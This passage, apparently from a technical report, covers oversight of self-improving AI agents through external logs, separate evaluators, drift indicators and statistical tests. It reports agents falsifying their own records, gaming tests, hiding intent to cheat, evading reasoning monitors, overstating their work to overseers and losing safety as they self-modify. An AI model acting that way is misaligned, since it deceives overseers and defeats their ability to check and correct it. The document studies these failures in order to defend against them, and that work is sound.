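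The witness has to be independent of whoever runs the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log the operator controls may show tampering, but a reader still has to trust the operator. Hashes of the log also need to reach the witness often. With one hash a day, someone could rewrite up to a day of history before the witness had anything to compare it with, and a fast system can make several changes in that time. Sending a hash after every accepted change adds almost no overhead.

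An operator could also keep two logs and show them to different readers, which is called a split view. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), the designers of Certificate Transparency, a public logging scheme for the certificates that identify websites, recognised this risk but left the remedy to later work. *NovaFabric* requires several independent witnesses to sign each checkpoint before a reader accepts it, so an operator who wanted to show two histories would need the witnesses to sign both.

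### False entries and missing ones

A witness cannot verify that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If a self-improving system records "all tests passed" without running any, the chain will still protect that false entry from alteration.

Dai and colleagues gave aider, a coding agent, a hash chain over its own record and then made it falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain was still valid in all 28 runs, but a log kept outside the agent exposed the falsification each time.

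The outside log works because an agent has to call its model and act on its surroundings. The researchers recorded every request and reply between agent and model, and every process started or file changed. A program then compared this log with the agent's own record. Anything only in the outside log was an omission, and anything only in the agent's record was an invention or a rewrite. In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before any of the records existed. The program found 64 of 66 planted alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records as containing anything false.

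It also correctly flagged 15 of those unaltered records as incomplete. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls at once and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. The resulting records still look orderly. Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second log. When three people read each record, the majority noticed 37% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10% of the clean records.

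The comparison has weak points. A model that had the rules and the outside log got 35 fabrications past the checker by repeating sentences from earlier in the run. After a one-line fix, all 50 further attempts failed. The outside log contains the exit code of a run's last command but not its output, so a false account of that output can go undetected. The runs also lasted at most seven minutes, whereas a self-improvement run can last two weeks.

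A harness that gives its own model false results is harder to catch, because the log of model traffic contains the false results too. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed failing test results to passing ones before the model saw them. The process log still had the true exit codes, and it exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment needed something similar. Counting the processes that the sandbox actually started would have measured tool use without relying on the agent's code.

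The outside log required about 230 lines of code, a short rule for each record format, and about 2.8 times as much storage as the records it checked. An operator could falsify this log too, but the model provider keeps its own copy of each call. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the log exactly.

Yue Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no amount of sealing can replace a second writer. If a system makes a change that bypasses the gate and never logs it, its log, signatures, chain and the witness's copy of the latest hash are the same as if it had made only the changes that passed. A check that reads only these must give the same answer in both cases, so it can never soundly conclude that every change passed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a chained log with hashes published on a blockchain, lists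 this kind of completeness as something it does not try to provide.

But one proven exception is enough to disprove the claim. For self-improving systems, the server that starts new versions is a good second writer, because it can log the fingerprint of each version it launches. A reader can then check that list against the gate's decisions. A launched version with no gate decision has bypassed the gate. If the gate's log for that day is missing, the right verdict is "undecided", and Zhao would report the missing log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

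### Scoring on a separate machine

The evaluator needs the same separation. One machine runs the candidate in a fresh sandbox and collects only its answers. A second machine, which the candidate cannot reach, holds the tests and scoring code, computes the score and writes it directly to the log. If a candidate overwrites its own accuracy with 1.0, as in the tampering example from the previous section, the logged score does not change.

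Separate machines do not stop a candidate from exploiting the tests it is legitimately given. It can hard-code answers it has seen, or produce output that passes a poorly written checker. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, encountered this when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours if they were left out, with an uncertainty range from 13 to 11,400. Because all three figures come from the same runs, the rule for scoring cheating attempts should be fixed before the run starts and kept in the evaluator's files.

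A frozen evaluator also goes out of date. METR's 270-hour figure lies far beyond the range in which METR trusts its own tasks. Once most versions solve every task, the score stops separating good changes from bad ones. Freezing can also preserve a mistake, like the wrong target in the model by Lo and Zhao. Zhang and colleagues propose letting the tasks evolve along with the agent, which would keep the tasks challenging but would let the system influence part of the evaluator again.

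It seems better to let people change the evaluator, but only through a procedure that leaves its own entries in the log:

1. A named person proposes the change and gives the reason. The system may report a faulty test, and its report may well be correct, but it cannot edit the test.
2. Someone else approves the change before anyone sees how it affects the current best version's score.
3. The team runs the old and new evaluators on the same stored versions, including the latest one.
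4. The log receives the fingerprints of both evaluators, both sets of scores and the date of the switch. The team keeps the old evaluator in working order.

Running both evaluators matters because a change in the tests can look like progress. In the invented example from the previous section, the team doubled the time limit at version 45, and the score rose from 40 to 46. If version 44 solves 45 tasks when rerun with the new limit, then five of the six extra tasks came from the longer limit, and version 45's own change may have contributed one. The rerun takes one extra evaluation, which is much less work than spending weeks building on a change that did nothing.

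### Explanations the system writes about itself

The code comment in version 114 described the edit accurately but did not indicate its effect on the score. Explanations like this can still help reviewers find the relevant code and test a prediction, but they are weak evidence that a change is sound.

Research agents can also present their own work too favourably. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a study in which agents had six days to work on the research question of an unpublished paper. The researchers who wrote that paper graded the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents had consulted several automated reviewers, which raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers. But the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient automated reviewer and cited it in their final reports. An overseer with the full set of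 reviews would have been better informed than one who read only the report.

A model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers or acts, is often more candid than its reports. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that the company's reasoning models often stated plainly that they planned to cheat, and that another model could detect this by reading the reasoning. But the system also produces this reasoning, and how candid it is depends on how people treat it. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi reports from Google's safety documents that Gemini 4 Argon can often get past a monitor that reads its reasoning, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does.

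### Keeping records out of training

Training a model on its written reasoning can make that reasoning less honest. OpenAI penalised its models for "bad thoughts", reasoning that openly planned to cheat. The penalty did not stop most of the misbehaviour, and it led the models to hide their intent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning could have mistaken this for an improvement. OpenAI recommends against strong training pressure on written reasoning, even when the text is unfit to show to users. A company can instead have a separate model write a cleaned-up version for users.

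A model can avoid a penalty on admitted shortcuts by giving up the shortcuts, which lowers its task reward, or by no longer admitting them, which does not. Training therefore favours leaving out the admission.

The same pressure can arise in a system whose weights never change. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates take a shortcut and ten of them mention it in their change records. A gate that rejects candidates for the mention removes those ten and keeps the ten that did not mention it, whose prompts and habits later versions then inherit. The gate has halved the number of shortcuts, but the remaining ones are harder to find because none is recorded. Over many rounds, the records would become less informative.

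Overseers still have to act on what they read, or there is no point in keeping records. An admission in a change record can justify an investigation, but the decision to reject a change should rest on evidence the system did not write, such as the diff, the process log or a rerun of the tests. Rewards and parent selection should likewise depend on external measurements of what the system did, with no credit for a reassuring description or a well-argued reason.

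The planning stage in HarnessX reads an archive of rejected candidates, which makes sense for ordinary failures. But if the archive also explains how reviewers caught each integrity violation, later versions could use it to avoid detection. Zhang and colleagues saw less cheating when they hid their checking functions, so it is probably worth storing those explanations where the system can't read them. The system will then sometimes propose the same forbidden edit again, and someone will have to reject it.

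## What to measure across many versions

Reviewing changes one at a time can miss drift, so someone also has to measure every version the same way and compare the results over time. The panel below has only five kinds of indicator because few people will keep reading fifty charts for months. It suits one self-modifying system, but a company that uses its models to build new ones also needs broader measures.

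| Indicator | How to compute it | Worrying direction | What can fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Share of anchor tasks solved; gain on selection tasks minus gain on anchor tasks | Anchor score flat while the selection score climbs | Anchor tasks that have leaked |
| Safety behaviour | On fixed tasks: share of harmful requests refused, of runs with a risky tool call, of runs that leak a planted secret | Fewer refusals, more risky calls or leaks | Testing a version without its live memory and tools |
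| Where edits land | Share of the last 20 changes that touch each part of the system | A shift towards logging, permissions, safety instructions or the improvement procedure | One-line edits that matter more than long ones |
| Growth | Permissions held and used, computing cost per task, lines of code | Growth without a gain in ability | One general tool that can do almost anything |
| Variety | Effective number of branches among recent versions | A fall towards one | Versions that differ in wording but behave alike |

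### Ability, and why selection scores wear out

Selection tests are the tasks used to choose parents and accept changes. Anchor tests are tasks that stay the same for the whole run and are not used for either purpose. A team needs scores on both, because selecting versions by their scores inflates those scores even when no version cheats.

Suppose 80 versions all have a true success rate of 50%, and each attempts 60 tasks. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/60), or about 6.5 percentage points. If the results vary independently, the best of the 80 will score about 66% on average. The same version would score about 50% on average on 60 new tasks.

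Fresh tasks correct for luck, but not for tests that reward the wrong thing. In Lo and Zhao's model, measured progress has the same long-run rate whether the target is right or wrong, so a rising selection score can't show which it is. Anchor tests can reveal a wrong target only if they don't share the mistake, so they should come from someone who didn't write the selection tests.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues kept separate test tasks for the final evaluation. For paper review they also had a validation set, but the system used validation scores to choose parents, so only the test tasks gave independent evidence. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, the median score over five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection, and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, most of which the system had not seen. These gains of 20.0 and 18.3 points are close, so most of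 the improvement was real. Comparing only the final scores would suggest more overfitting, because they differ by 7.3 points, but the starting agent already had a gap of 5.6. The panel therefore compares gains rather than levels.

Anchor tests stop being independent once their results influence the system. The improvement agent may find old anchor scores in a folder it can read, or the tasks may be public and end up in the training data of the next underlying model. A team can also compromise the tests by running five searches and deploying the version with the best anchor score, because it has then used the tests for selection, even if the system never saw them. To detect these problems, the team can keep a second anchor set sealed and open it perhaps every 20 versions. If scores rise on the regular set but not on the sealed one, the regular set has probably leaked and the team should replace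 it.

### Safety behaviour can fall while ability rises

Three rates cover most of what a small panel can measure about safety. The team sends each version a fixed set of harmful requests and counts refusals. It should also send harmless requests that sound alarming, so that a version that refuses everything doesn't look safe. For the second rate, the team sets tasks that have a risky shortcut, such as deleting files without checking them, and counts how often the version takes it. For the third, it plants a fake password in the files and counts the runs in which the password appears in a reply or an outgoing message.

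Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how such rates change when agents improve themselves. They use "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful results, and they looked for it in the model's weights, memory, tools, and workflow (the sequence of model calls that produces an answer). The table shows results for three of these four routes.

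| Route and system | Safety measure | Before and after | Ability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: Absolute Zero (7B coding model) | Malicious-code requests refused | 31.3% to 0.6% | Maths problems: 54.0% to 72.6% |
| Model: SEAgent | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% to 55.3% | Tasks in a code editor: 13.0% to 40.5% |
| Memory: SE-Agent | Malicious-code requests refused | 99.4% to 54.4% | Software issues: 46.0% to 60.0% |
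| Workflow: AFlow | Malicious-code requests refused | 36.3% to 5.6% | Coding exercises: 81.6% to 93.3% |

These systems changed while working on ordinary coding and computer tasks, with nobody attacking them. They received harmful requests only in the tests before and after. A team that measured only ability would have counted all four as successes.

In the model route, Absolute Zero sets itself coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. Shao and colleagues tested four versions, and all became less safe. Their rates of safe answers on HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests, fell by 4.5 to 7.8 points. The researchers found nothing harmful in the data the 7B coding model had generated. When they instead used ordinary supervised training on that model's own correct solutions, its rate of safe answers was 52.3%, compared with 63.5% after the original method. They suspect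 that the pressure to succeed at tasks caused the decline, though they call this test preliminary. SEAgent, which operates a computer, refused before training to put a frightening image into a video to scare viewers, but did so afterwards. Its overall rate also did not show that unsafe actions on phishing websites rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, while those involving reCAPTCHA tests fell from 44.4% to 12.5%.

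SE-Agent's weights never changed, but summarising strategies from three rounds of past coding work and reading them before new tasks nearly halved its refusals. In another memory experiment, the researchers gave seven models rated records of earlier customer interactions in 40 cases across sales, service, medicine and finance. No model responded unsafely without the records, but in a run with them that human judges also checked, GPT-5 did so in 14 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. In one medical case, an agent answered a person who had been shot with reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote the records by hand and gave the harmful choice high ratings, so the result measures how easily memory can mislead a model, not how often this would happen in practice.

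Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse by giving agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The agent could write a tool during the harmless first task and reuse it in the more sensitive second one. Across eight models, agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely, about half the time because the tool was flawed and half because they used a sound tool carelessly. In a separate example, an agent removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then reused the same tool on medical records and left in ages and postcodes, which can identify patients. The experiment had no comparison group that wrote new code each time, so it doesn't show how much of the risk comes from reuse. The researchers also simulated an attack by hiding malicious code in copies of popular GitHub projects. The most careful model refused to turn these projects into tools only 7.3% of the time.

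AFlow's final workflow made three independent attempts and picked one. Although this looked harmless, the picking step tended to prefer more detailed answers, which were more harmful when the request was to write malware.

The mitigations helped, but where there was an original level to return to, none restored it:

- Extra safety training on 1,000 examples raised the safe-answer rate of one Absolute Zero model from 59.5% to 62.75%. It had started at 64.0%.
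- An instruction to treat memories as reference only raised SE-Agent's refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, with no loss of coding ability on a 50-task test.
- An instruction to assess a project's safety before making a tool from it raised refusals from 7.3% to 69.0% for one model.
- A safety sentence in AFlow's picking step raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%.

The researchers suggest a security scan when an agent creates its own tool and another check each time the tool is reused, but they did not test this.

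These models are now old, but later studies found the same pattern. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), refusal rates in three model families fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 steps of self-evolution, with most of the loss in the first 200. The paper predicts larger losses in longer runs, although its curves had levelled off by the end. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) traces some failures to harmless experience. A record of successful actions, such as how to light something, can lead an agent in a household setting to act when it would otherwise have declined. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) covers 21 combinations of agents and methods for learning reusable skills, and found that usefulness rose in 15 and harm on malicious tasks rose in 17. Those agents encountered malicious tasks while learning, so this is weaker evidence about drift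 without an attacker.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal-assistant agents that edited their own harnesses with frozen copies that did not. The self-editing agents completed 47.2% of tasks and the frozen copies 35.7%, while their safety failure rates were 43.9% and 0%. The 0% overstates the frozen copies' safety, because the researchers searched for tasks on which the frozen copy stayed safe and the self-editing agent failed. Across all the candidate tasks tried in that search, the failure rates were 32% for the self-editing agents and 24% for the frozen copies. This difference is probably closer to the ordinary effect, though it also comes from a search for failures.

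How often to test depends on what the system can change. When Shao and colleagues tested Absolute Zero every 10 steps, its safety fell gradually. A customer-service agent with a growing memory, tested every 10 rounds, was stable until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. In the preceding ten rounds it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then associated refunds with good ratings. A monthly average would have been useless for an agent like that. Each version also needs testing with the memory, tools and instructions it uses in service, because the agents in the 40 memory cases were perfectly safe with an empty memory.

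### Where the edits land, and what the system can reach

Change records already contain the diffs, so a short script can sort each changed file into a category, such as prompts, memory, tools, control code, logging or the improvement procedure. The panel then shows each category's share of the last 20 changes. Edits to logging, permissions and safety instructions are rare and important enough to list individually, because a share gives a one-line change to a permissions file the same weight as a rewritten help message.

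Das and colleagues let agents edit only one part of themselves at a time. In the cases the researchers' search found, agents that edited tools and skills failed 55.8% of safety tests, compared with 38.8% for those that edited their standing instructions and 37.1% for those that edited how their memory worked. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if the caller asked it to. In the standing instructions, many failures came from new rules containing words such as "always" or "default", which overrode the safety text at the top of the file. Counting such rules is a crude measure, but it takes seconds, and a person can read every one.

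Text can also gain authority without changing. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, describes how an observation can become evidence, then an instruction, then a workflow rule, and finally authority to use a tool. It stresses that an update's usefulness in one setting is not permission to use it more widely. The script should therefore flag any text that moves from memory into instructions or tools, even if the words stay the same.

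To track growth, the panel should include the number of tools, accounts, network addresses and writable folders, the compute used per task, and the number of lines of code. An increase in any of these is not bad in itself. The warning signs are compute per task that doubles while the anchor score stays flat, and a new permission that no task needed.

Permissions can also create risks in combination. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a tool that reads files, one that summarises and one that sends email. An operator might reasonably allow each one, but together they can send private data outside the organisation. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, and longer chains add more, so tests cannot cover every combination.

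A count of tools can mislead, because one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's two original tools could run any shell command. It is better to also count what the system did, using the outside log of processes and network traffic to find the addresses it contacted for the first time this week and the folders it wrote to. Counting lines of code is misleading when a version installs an outside library, which adds thousands of lines that aren't in its own files.

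### Variety, and which versions to follow

To measure variety, the team can group the latest 20 or so versions by the ancestor they shared, for example, 30 versions ago. If pᵢ is the share of recent versions in branch i, the effective number of branches is 1/Σpᵢ². Shares of 50%, 25% and 25% give 1/0.375, or about 2.7. If the figure drops to 1, every recent version descends from the same ancestor and has inherited whatever is wrong with it. The calculation should leave out older versions because an archive that never deletes anything will always look varied.

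Variety also matters for ability. Zhang and colleagues found that the hyperagents, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, made little progress without an archive. But branches can differ only in wording. A quick check is to compare which anchor tasks the branches solve, since branches that pass and fail the same tasks probably offer little real variety.

The team also has to decide which versions the other indicators should describe. The lineage of the best version shows how the system in use developed, and it is short enough to read. But it leaves out every version that didn't lead to the best one, which makes progress look smoother and more purposeful than it was. *Approaches to Macroevolution* describes the same error in biology, where focusing on the leading edge of a spreading group can create the appearance of a trend. For example, tracing the ancestry of today's large horses suggests steady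 growth, but horses hardly changed in size for their first 35 million years, and some later branches shrank.

The average over the whole archive has the opposite problem, because it includes versions that will never have descendants. A third option is to weight each version by its chance of becoming a parent. Suppose an archive contains nine old versions that solve 20% of tasks and refuse 95% of harmful requests, and one new version that solves 50% and refuses 60%. The simple average refusal rate is 91.5%. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule, if none of the ten has children yet, the new version has a weight of 0.5 and the old ones 0.047 each, so the weighted average is about 76%. The next child will most likely come from the new version, which has the weakest refusals but makes up only a tenth of the simple average. For a small panel, it makes sense to plot the version in use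 and the parent-weighted average together.

### A rising average with nothing behind it

If the average number of permissions in the archive keeps rising, selection may be favouring versions with more permissions because they score better. The average could also rise without such selection if the archive started with almost no permissions and could only spread towards more. The biologist Daniel McShea calls the first a driven trend and the second a passive trend. *A Simple Model of Unbounded Evolutionary Versatility as a Largest-Scale Trend* recounts Stephen Jay Gould's image of a passive trend, in which a drunkard walking at random beside a wall ends up further from it without trying to leave it.

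In this invented example, a run starts with 256 identical versions that have only the basic permissions. Each version has one child. A quarter of the children gain a permission, a quarter lose one, and half stay the same. If the parent has no extra permissions, a child that would have lost one stays the same instead. The archive keeps every version.

| Generation | 0 extra | 1 extra | 2 extra | 3 extra | 4 extra | Generation average | Archive average |
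|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 192 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 160 | 80 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 140 | 84 | 28 | 4 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 126 | 84 | 36 | 9 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

The average number of extra permissions rises in every generation, and one version now has four. Yet the typical change from parent to child is zero. Between generations 3 and 4, 163 children had the same number as their parents, 64 had more and 29 had fewer. The excess of gains over losses comes entirely from the children of the 140 parents with no extra permissions. These children had none to lose, and 35 gained one. Among the children of the other 116 parents, 29 gained permissions and 29 lost them.

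Comparing parents with children is therefore the most useful test, but only for parents away from the floor. In *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria*, Moya, Oliver and colleagues (2020) followed McShea's advice and kept only pairs in which both ancestor and descendant were above the average. In the example, that filter would keep 29 gains but only 8 losses, because it discards the children that fell back to zero. An archive records every parent, so filtering on the parent alone is possible and safer. Moya and colleagues also checked whether the minimum had risen, since a rising minimum usually points to a driven trend. In an archive, this check works only on recent versions, because the original version is never removed. Their results varied with the measure of complexity. On one measure, 36 descendants were above their ancestors and 2 were below, while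 on another 15 were above and 15 below.

A more direct test is to rerun the process with selection turned off. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, did this with simulated creatures controlled by small neural networks. They recorded every birth and death in a normal run, then repeated the run with births and deaths at the same times but chose at random which creatures reproduced and which died. Over ten pairs of runs, selection made the complexity of the creatures' neural activity rise faster for about the first 4,000 of 30,000 steps. Selection then held complexity level, and the random runs overtook the normal ones by about step 7,000.

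A team could do the same with a self-improving agent by choosing parents at random and tracking permissions and code size. This should take much less compute than a full run because random choice needs no test scores. It could also reveal a cause that biology lacks, since the language models that write the edits may add code more readily than they remove it. Children would then be larger than their parents even without selection.

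The remedy for growth in permissions depends on its cause, although the version with four extra permissions is equally risky whatever the cause. If selection is driving the growth, the team has to change what the evaluator rewards. If the editing model adds too many permissions, a new editing prompt may be enough. If the trend is passive, a cap or regular removal of unused permissions works, because nothing is driving the number back up.

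### What the panel misses

Each indicator on the panel tracks a problem that somebody has already thought of. Shao and colleagues say that nobody can foresee every form of misevolution, and they name two they didn't test, wasted resources and the amplification of social biases. They also warn that malicious code in an outside tool can stay dormant during the first tests and run only when it receives a particular input. A person who reads a few randomly chosen live runs each week, without a checklist, has some chance of noticing a problem that has no indicator yet.

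Monitoring a model's written reasoning has a similar gap. Das and colleagues trained a monitor on the reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from edited instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those that came from tools and skills. The reasoning can look normal when the fault is inside a tool, so somebody has to check the tool's output too.

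Systems that behave differently during tests are even harder to measure. A fixed anchor test is easy to recognise because every version sees the same wording and invented names. Selection can produce test-specific behaviour without any intention to deceive. If a gate rejects every version that fails a safety test, the versions that pass include some that are safe only on that test. A reviewer can find the cause in the diff if it is a line of harness code that looks for the test's format, but not if it is in the weights.

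Teams can run the same safety measures on samples of real work and compare the results with those from tests. If a version takes risky shortcuts in 1% of tests and 6% of real tasks, the test results no longer describe its normal behaviour. The comparison has to allow for differences between real tasks and tests, and it can't detect behaviour whose trigger is too rare to appear in either sample.

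## Telling a slow trend from noise

An agent's score varies from run to run even when nobody changes the agent. A small drop from one version to the next may therefore be noise, and a reviewer has good reason to let it pass. But if every version loses a little, the losses add up even though each one looks like chance.

### Why each step looks harmless

Suppose a team runs 100 test tasks on every version. Version 0 solves 80% of them on average, and each later version truly solves one percentage point fewer than its parent. The standard error of the difference between two scores, which is roughly how far chance alone moves it, is

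SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = √(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.79 × 0.21/100) ≈ 5.7 points,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of tasks. The true loss of 1 point is less than a fifth of that. A test that gives a false alarm for 5% of unchanged versions would notice this loss only about 7% of the time. By version 20 the success rate is 60%. The difference from version 0 is then 20 points with a standard error of 6.3, or about 3 standard errors, and chance produces a fall that large less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

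More tasks help only slowly. To notice a one-point loss four times in five, the team would need about 20,000 tasks per version.

Pairing, in which both versions attempt the same tasks, helps more because the team can set aside the tasks on which they agree. The standard error becomes roughly √(d/n), where d is the share of tasks on which the two versions get different results. In Wang and Qi's control run, 8% of outcomes differed although nothing had changed. At that rate, the standard error on 100 tasks is 2.8 points, half the unpaired figure, and 5,000 tasks would be enough instead of 20,000. But a one-point loss on 100 tasks is still only about a third of a standard error.

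The exact paired test counts the tasks a change fixed (n₊) and the tasks it broke (n₋). If the change had no effect, each of these M = n₊ + n₋ tasks was equally likely to be fixed or broken, so the chance of at least n₊ fixes equals the chance of at least n₊ heads in M fair coin tosses. The invented version 42 from the example record fixed seven tasks and broke three, and the chance of at least seven fixes in ten is 17%. Its gate accepted any net gain of three or more tasks, so a useless edit that flips ten tasks would pass about one time in six.

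In the 100-task example without pairing, a gate that rejects only proven losses would pass 93% of changes that truly lose a point. A gate that accepts only proven gains would pass about 3% of those changes, but it would also reject 93% of changes that truly gain a point. Teams that want quick progress have a strong reason to choose the first gate.

### How HarnessX lost ground

*HarnessX* tested its system on five benchmarks, with three models doing the tasks, for up to 15 rounds each. Scores rose in 14 of the 15 combinations, by 1.1 to 44.0 points, and the average gain over all 15 was 14.5 points. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained most, going from 53.0% to 97.0% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. These are peak scores on the same tasks that guided the edits, and there were no held-out tests, so the true gains are probably smaller, by an unknown amount.

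Peak scores also don't show what happened afterwards. With GPT-5.4 on 55 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 45.5% to 63.6% in round 3, then fell to 50.9% by round 5.

The clearest case of slow damage is a telecom test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to follow a written policy in customer-service conversations. Compliance began at 89.5%. The system added a "reminder" rule in each of rounds 2 to 6. Compliance reached 100% in round 4 but fell to 94.7% by round 6, as newer rules conflicted with older ones. A sixth reminder in round 7 lowered it to 80.7%. Compliance recovered to 99.1% by round 9, after the system replaced the reminders with a structural edit.

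HarnessX has a gate that should reject any edit that breaks a previously solved task. The researchers blame its failure on their scoring, which counts a task as passed if at least one of two independent attempts succeeds. A task with chance p of success per attempt therefore passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The table shows a steady loss of ten points per attempt.

| Chance per attempt | Chance of passing | Fall from the row above |
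|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 3 points |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 5 points |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 7 points |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 9 points |

An agent whose success rate per attempt drops from 0.9 to 0.7 fails three times as often, but its best-of-two score falls by only 8 points. As the success rate continues to decline steadily, the score falls by larger and larger amounts, which fits the sudden collapse in round 7. Recording the average of both attempts would avoid this distortion without requiring more attempts.

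Two-try scoring is probably not the whole explanation, since the recorded score had already fallen by 5.3 points between rounds 4 and 6. The settings also ignore changes of up to 5% in a single round, so a larger fall can go unflagged if it is spread over two rounds. Some tolerance is unavoidable, because if 103 tasks each pass 99% of the time, at least one will fail by luck in about 64% of rounds, and a gate with no tolerance would reject most good edits. But losses can accumulate when the tolerance applies afresh each round.

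A similar loss occurred on GAIA, where the researchers used a single harness for all 103 tasks, with GPT-5.4 doing the tasks. The score started at 73.8%, peaked at the same value in round 4, and was 49.5% after round 15. Sampling noise with 103 tasks is about ±8.5 points, too little to explain the 24.3-point drop. The main results report the peak score, so they list this run as a gain of 0.0.

In a comparison run, the system kept several variants of the harness and sent each task to the variant with the best record on similar tasks. When an edit helped some tasks and hurt others, the system put it in a new variant and left the original unchanged. The score reached 87.4% and was still at that level at the end. The run used 107.8 million tokens instead of 143.7 million. A simpler design, in which one agent proposed all the edits, reached 86.4% with variants, so keeping the variants separate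 seems to matter more than the proposal pipeline.

The 87.4% probably overstates how well the variants perform, because the system chose a variant for each group of tasks using past results on those same tasks. Splitting tasks among variants also makes a decline harder to detect. If four variants share 103 tasks, each gets about 26, and the standard error of an unpaired difference between two success rates near 80% is then about 11 percentage points.

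### Two early signs, and a gain that was partly false

Before the telecom collapse, the model that criticises proposals flagged that "All 5 prior ships occupy the same bucket", meaning that every accepted edit was of one type. It approved the sixth anyway, because no losses were on record and 41 of the 45 improvements the system had predicted across the five rounds had happened. But those predictions covered only improvements, and Lin and colleagues found that such systems are poor at predicting damage.

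In a different run, with Sonnet 4.6 on ALFWorld, the warning was falling prediction accuracy. The share of predicted improvements that happened dropped from 80% in round 3 to 0% in round 7. Most edits in that period changed only the prompt, and each round gained less than a point. The one structural edit produced one of its seven predicted improvements.

HarnessX instructs its critic to block a type of edit if it has accepted that type in at least two of the last three rounds and fewer than 40% of the predictions came true. The rule did not apply to the telecom run, which had an extreme concentration of edits but 91% prediction accuracy. It seems safer to let either concentration or low accuracy alone trigger a comparison with a much older version.

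Neither sign would have caught the partly false gain from the Wikipedia tool on GAIA, where some tasks passed only because their answers matched the checker's patterns. The edit behind the gain was the first change to the tools in ten rounds, most of the predictions made for it came true, and a chart of scores would have shown only a rise. The planning stage flagged the problem in round 12, and the resulting edit restricted the tool to tasks where a second source could confirm the result.

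### Comparison with a fixed ancestor

The direct remedy for slow decline is to test each new version against an old one as well as against its parent. Medical regulators face the same problem in drug trials. Under a "non-inferiority" rule, a new drug may be slightly worse than the existing one, so after a series of such approvals the newest drug can be much worse than the original. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) calls this "bio-creep" and studies it in medical software that keeps updating itself.

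Under one rule, an update is acceptable if it loses no more than a set margin on any measure and gains on at least one. Suppose the margin is 2 points and a blood test has two measures, the share of sick people it detects and the share of healthy people it clears. One update gains 0.1 points on the first measure and loses 2 on the second. The next loses 2 on the first and gains 0.1 on the second. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.9 points. An AI system could lose ability and safety in the same way.

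Feng and colleagues compare a policy that tests against the current version with one that tests against the version originally approved. The original is a more stable reference, but using it allows the system to lose all its gains. A product that rose from 80% to 90% could fall to 78% and still pass. In their simulations, gradual decline occurred regularly under policies without a limit on the overall error rate. A team therefore needs two references, the original version and the best later version that a person has reviewed. It should retest the later version before using it as a reference, because the version with the highest of many scores probably benefited from luck.

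The old version has to run again alongside the new one, on the same tasks and the same day, because its stored score may no longer apply. The GAIA benchmark, for example, depends on live websites that change or go offline. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) similarly notes that standard methods for long series of tests control errors only if the data keep the same distribution throughout.

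### The cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart uses the scores of every version, whereas a comparison with an ancestor uses only two. E. S. Page published the method in 1954, according to *Many Steps into One* (2026). Factories use it mainly to detect gradual shifts, according to Maghsoodloo's course notes, *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (2013).

The team first converts each score x into standard units, z = (x − μ₀)/σ. Here μ₀ is the average score of the reference version and σ is how much that score varies between runs, which the team can measure by running the reference version perhaps twenty times. The chart then keeps a running total. In the form for falling scores, which JMP, a maker of statistics software, documents, the total is

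Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ − (zₜ + k)), with S₀ = 0.

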